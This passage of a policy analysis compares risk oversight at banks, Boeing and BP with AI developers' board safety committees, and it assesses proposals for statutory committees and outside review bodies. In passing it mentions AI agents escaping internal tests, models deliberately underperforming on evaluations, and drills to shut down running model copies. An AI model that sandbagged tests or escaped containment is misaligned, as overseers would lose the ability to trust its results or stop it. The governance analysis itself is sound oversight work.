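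The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Apparently, even large losses did not change how they did business. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to separate the effect of risk management from that of a bank's culture. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but accepted that the two effects are very difficult to tell apart.

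The study is weaker evidence about committees than about risk management in general. When the researchers analysed board oversight and the risk officer's power separately, banks with better board oversight had fewer bad loans and smaller share price falls during the crisis, while banks with a more powerful risk officer had higher profits. But when they followed each bank over the full period, neither factor alone had a statistically significant link with risk.

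Only 40% of the banks in the study had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them had one by 2008, so having one was not enough to protect a bank from the crisis. In about 69% of the yearly observations, the risk committee had no independent director with experience in finance. An AI safety committee without an AI researcher would have a similar gap in expertise.

Bank investors rewarded strong risk management only once the financial crisis had begun. Banks that scored higher on risk management had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but scores and returns were not linked in normal years. If AI investors behave similarly, directors who build strong controls should not expect them to raise the share price before an accident.

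*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) used a method better suited to finding causes, and its result was less favourable. It found no evidence that either a risk committee or a chief risk officer affected bank risk. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law passed after the crisis, listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had until July 2015 to set up a risk committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The study compared banks just above a threshold with similar banks just below it to see whether risk changed when a bank had to comply.

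Committees may still be useful despite this finding. A comparison around $10 billion or $50 billion reveals little about the largest banks, and a few fairly calm years may be too short a period to detect protection against rare disasters. Also, Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, while the later study examined the effect of legally requiring a committee or an officer. A bank can meet such a requirement with busy directors and a risk officer whom traders ignore. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk managers without real power "merely to satisfy bank supervisors".

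### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee, a regulator and internal limits on risk, and it still failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology firms deposited money, and it invested much of that money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and depositors began to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in the letter introducing its review, and blamed the board, senior managers and its own supervisors.

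The board did not receive adequate information. According to the Federal Reserve, management did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity shortage in its updates to directors until November 2022, four months before the collapse. The directors also put short-term profit ahead of managing risk. They tied executives' pay to earnings and stock returns, with no measure of risk, and often treated supervisors' complaints as paperwork.

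Silicon Valley Bank's treatment of its own risk limits is the closest parallel to an AI company changing its safety framework. The bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, management responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, instead of reducing the risk. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* adds that the bank also hired a consultant that month, whose report judged its deposits safer. Later that year, the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and management switched to less cautious assumptions. A director who saw only whether the bank was within its limits could have missed these changes. Directors needed to know which assumptions had changed and whether management had seen the bad result before changing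 them.

The chief risk officer was not much of a check either. Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes supervisors' complaint that the risk committee relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer's performance. A risk officer in that position formally answers to both the committee and the chief executive, but her career depends on the chief executive's opinion. The Independent reported that the bank then went without a chief risk officer for roughly a year while it was growing quickly. A risk committee should treat such a vacancy as an emergency.

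Supervisors identified many of these problems before the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve, they issued serious findings in May 2022 about the effectiveness of the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit. In August they lowered the bank's ratings and began to draft an informal enforcement agreement, but they were still working on it more than seven months later when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

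The supervisors' delay had several causes. They had rated the bank satisfactory in 2021 and were reluctant to reverse themselves within months. Staff also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Across the Federal Reserve, the number of supervisors fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors consider future risks as well as current financial indicators.

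Silicon Valley Bank failed too quickly for a committee to do much. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and management expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency facility. The Federal Reserve thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. An AI developer's committee could ask for a drill, perhaps one in which staff show, on a normal working day, how long it takes them to stop every running copy of a model.

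### Boeing and BP

Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the stockholders' lawsuit. This was a serious reform. The committee's first chair was a retired admiral, and a new internal safety organisation reported to both the committee and senior management.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers had opened it at the factory for rivet repairs, but nobody had recorded the work, so nobody knew to check the bolts afterwards. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also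 faulted the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections. A separate expert group had reported to the agency in February 2024 that it found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

No director could be expected to notice four missing bolts, but a safety committee can ask how often staff skip the record that would reveal such a mistake, and send an auditor to the factory to find out. The accident shows that a new committee with a direct line to safety staff cannot make up for a poor process several levels below it. It does not show that the committee was useless, because the committee may have helped to prevent other accidents.

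BP's problem had more to do with what its directors measured. In March 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In its January 2007 report, the Baker Panel distinguished personal safety, which includes preventing falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

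BP had relied heavily on injury rates to judge refinery safety. Those rates mostly reflect common, small accidents, so they can fall for years while the danger of an explosion grows. A committee of BP's board monitored safety, but the panel concluded that the board had not ensured that managers ran an effective process safety system at the American refineries. The panel recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to the directors annually for at least five years.

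BP's board appointed a monitor, but his work covered only the refineries. In April 2010, one of BP's wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. AI developers could easily make similar mistakes. A committee might track how often a released model refuses dangerous requests, which is easy to count and tends to improve, but learn nothing about whether agents are escaping from internal tests. An outside assessor hired to examine one training run will not notice a problem in another.

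### What AI developers have

Five features recur in these cases: independence, expertise, staff, direct access to whoever is in charge of risk, and a regulator with power over the company. No AI developer's committee clearly has all five. The table also includes control over the company's own risk rules, because the cases of Silicon Valley Bank and the AI frameworks suggest it matters just as much.

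| Feature | Large US banks | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Alphabet's risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent committee and chair | No executives; most members also sit on the company's board | Two directors who do not work for the company | Three independent directors |
| Expertise | At least one member experienced in managing risk at large financial firms | Two machine learning researchers | A drug company's chief executive and a former White House official | Mainly finance and business |
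| Staff | A risk-management function under the chief risk officer | None known | None known | Can hire its own advisers |
| Access to a risk officer | The officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive | Company leaders brief it; it was also to have regular contact with safety teams | The safety framework's officer reports to the board, not to this committee by name | Risk managers may contact members at any time |
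| Control of risk rules | The committee approves them | The chief executive decides; the SSC reviews and the board may reverse | The full board approves them | None in its charter |
| Public authority | Federal Reserve supervisors examine and rate the company's governance | State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general | The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general |

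OpenAI does best on expertise, though it has not answered the criticism that its Safety and Security Committee lacks its own staff. Alphabet's committee chair, Roger Ferguson, is a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve and would easily pass the Fed's test of experience. But that test requires knowledge of the particular industry's risks. Applied literally to AI, it would require someone who had managed the dangers of advanced models.

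The largest gap is that none of these AI companies has an equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer, who reports to the directors throughout the year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, but he normally reports to the board only after a decision. Any of these companies could create a similar post without a new law. To avoid Silicon Valley Bank's mistake, the board's risk committee would have to assess the officer's work itself, and the company should need the committee's consent to dismiss the officer.

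### Where the comparison breaks down

It will be hard to show that any kind of AI safety committee works, even if some do. Ellul and Yerramilli could use daily share prices and bad loans from dozens of banks over 16 years, whereas AI developers have had only a few serious public incidents. The developers' share prices may not help either, since they would not reflect most of the harm to outsiders.

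Standards are also more mature in the older industries. A bank's directors can compare its capital with a required minimum, and an aircraft inspector knows how many bolts should be in a door plug. Directors of an AI company may have to decide whether a model really failed a test or deliberately underperformed. Still, these older industries had trouble long after their standards matured. Silicon Valley Bank breached limits that its own board set, and Boeing workers did not follow the company's procedure for recording removed parts. Better tests for AI models would help a committee only if somebody also checked that staff ran them properly and did not adjust them after a bad result.

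The difference in inspectors may matter most. The Federal Reserve says it supervises banks because what directors and managers want is not perfectly aligned with what the public needs. At the end of 2022, it had 15 full-time staff on the team for Silicon Valley Bank alone. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter wanted 100 people for the AI Office's whole safety unit. Spread over ten developers, that would be ten people each, and they would also have other work. But very few companies build the most capable models, so a government could put a resident team in each of them for far less than it spends on supervising banks.

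In both industries, companies can outgrow their controls. A bank that passes $100 billion has more than a year before the stricter rules on risk committees apply, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated to prepare it for them early. One of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth. That is roughly true of most companies, but it's a poor excuse for a developer that can predict, from its own spending on computing power, when its next model will be much more capable.

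### A committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose a state law that would require a committee of three independent safety experts, modelled on the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and handles complaints about accounting. To help start-ups find members, they suggest that the National Venture Capital Association list AI researchers willing to serve on its website. They accept that the requirement would cost young companies money, but think the danger justifies the expense.

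Their main evidence that the present structures fail is the resignations at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on controlling highly capable AI, both left in May 2024, and several other safety staff had left in the months before. The resignations are good evidence that some experts had lost confidence in the company, but weaker evidence that a committee would have kept them, since they could have distrusted the committee too.

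The strongest objection comes from banking, where Dodd-Frank required risk committees and researchers found no evidence that they reduced risk. Fan and Nguyen call for more expertise on the committee than the bank rules do, which is an improvement. But their proposal has no equivalent of a chief risk officer who reports to the directors, and the committee would only advise on the company's rules. It would also begin with much less support than an audit committee gets from accounting standards, outside auditors and securities regulators.

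Fan and Nguyen's proposal covers only start-ups, so it would miss Alphabet and Meta unless lawmakers extended it. A company that disliked one state's requirement could reincorporate in another, although a federal law would prevent this. Fan and Nguyen also expect the committee to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", which would not narrow the gap between shareholders' interests and the public's.

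The proposal would still be worth having as a minimum, because it would end arguments about whether a board needs a safety committee. Lawmakers could borrow the missing parts from the bank rules: a committee with no other task, approval of the safety framework, and a risk officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone. Protecting the risk officer in this way would go further than the Federal Reserve's rules, but what happened at Silicon Valley Bank is a good reason to do it.

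### An outside body with binding decisions

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose that AI developers set up bodies outside the company to decide specific questions and publish their reasons. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what users may post. The company would have to obey the body's binding decisions and reply publicly to its other recommendations. It could not take back the body's funding, and members would serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for good cause. Members would also come from different parts of the world, because AI's dangers cross borders.

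The body that Yoshino and Lemos propose would judge the company by standards the company could not change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law. This addresses a problem seen at Silicon Valley Bank, where management could alter the assumptions behind a test it was failing. Yoshino and Lemos also criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secrecy, its trustees' one-year terms and shareholders' power to override it. Their proposal would be stronger on all three points.

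Members of the Oversight Board cite a respectable record. The board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them wholly or in part. However, the members are describing their own board's success, and the figure does not show whether the recommendations Meta rejected were the most expensive ones. The binding decisions also concern only individual posts, while the board's broader advice, which would matter most at an AI developer, is not binding. A similar board for an AI company might be able to block one release but not stop the company from loosening its safety framework.

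Delay also does less harm in content decisions than in decisions about models. If the Oversight Board takes two months to restore a post, its author loses two months of attention. A body that took two months to review each model would hold back many harmless ones, and if it reviewed models only after release, it could act too late. Its members would need secret test results that they could not fully explain in public. They would also be further from the staff than directors are, and even Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not get the information they needed.

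An outside body would be better suited to ruling on changes to a safety framework. These changes are less frequent than releases, involve fewer secrets and do most of their damage when a company rushes them. In the earlier example of a biological threshold, an outside body could have refused to let the higher threshold apply to the new model and published its reasons, while the board's committee decided whether to allow a limited release under the old threshold. The EU code already lets independent bodies share oversight, so a developer could try this arrangement without waiting for a new law.
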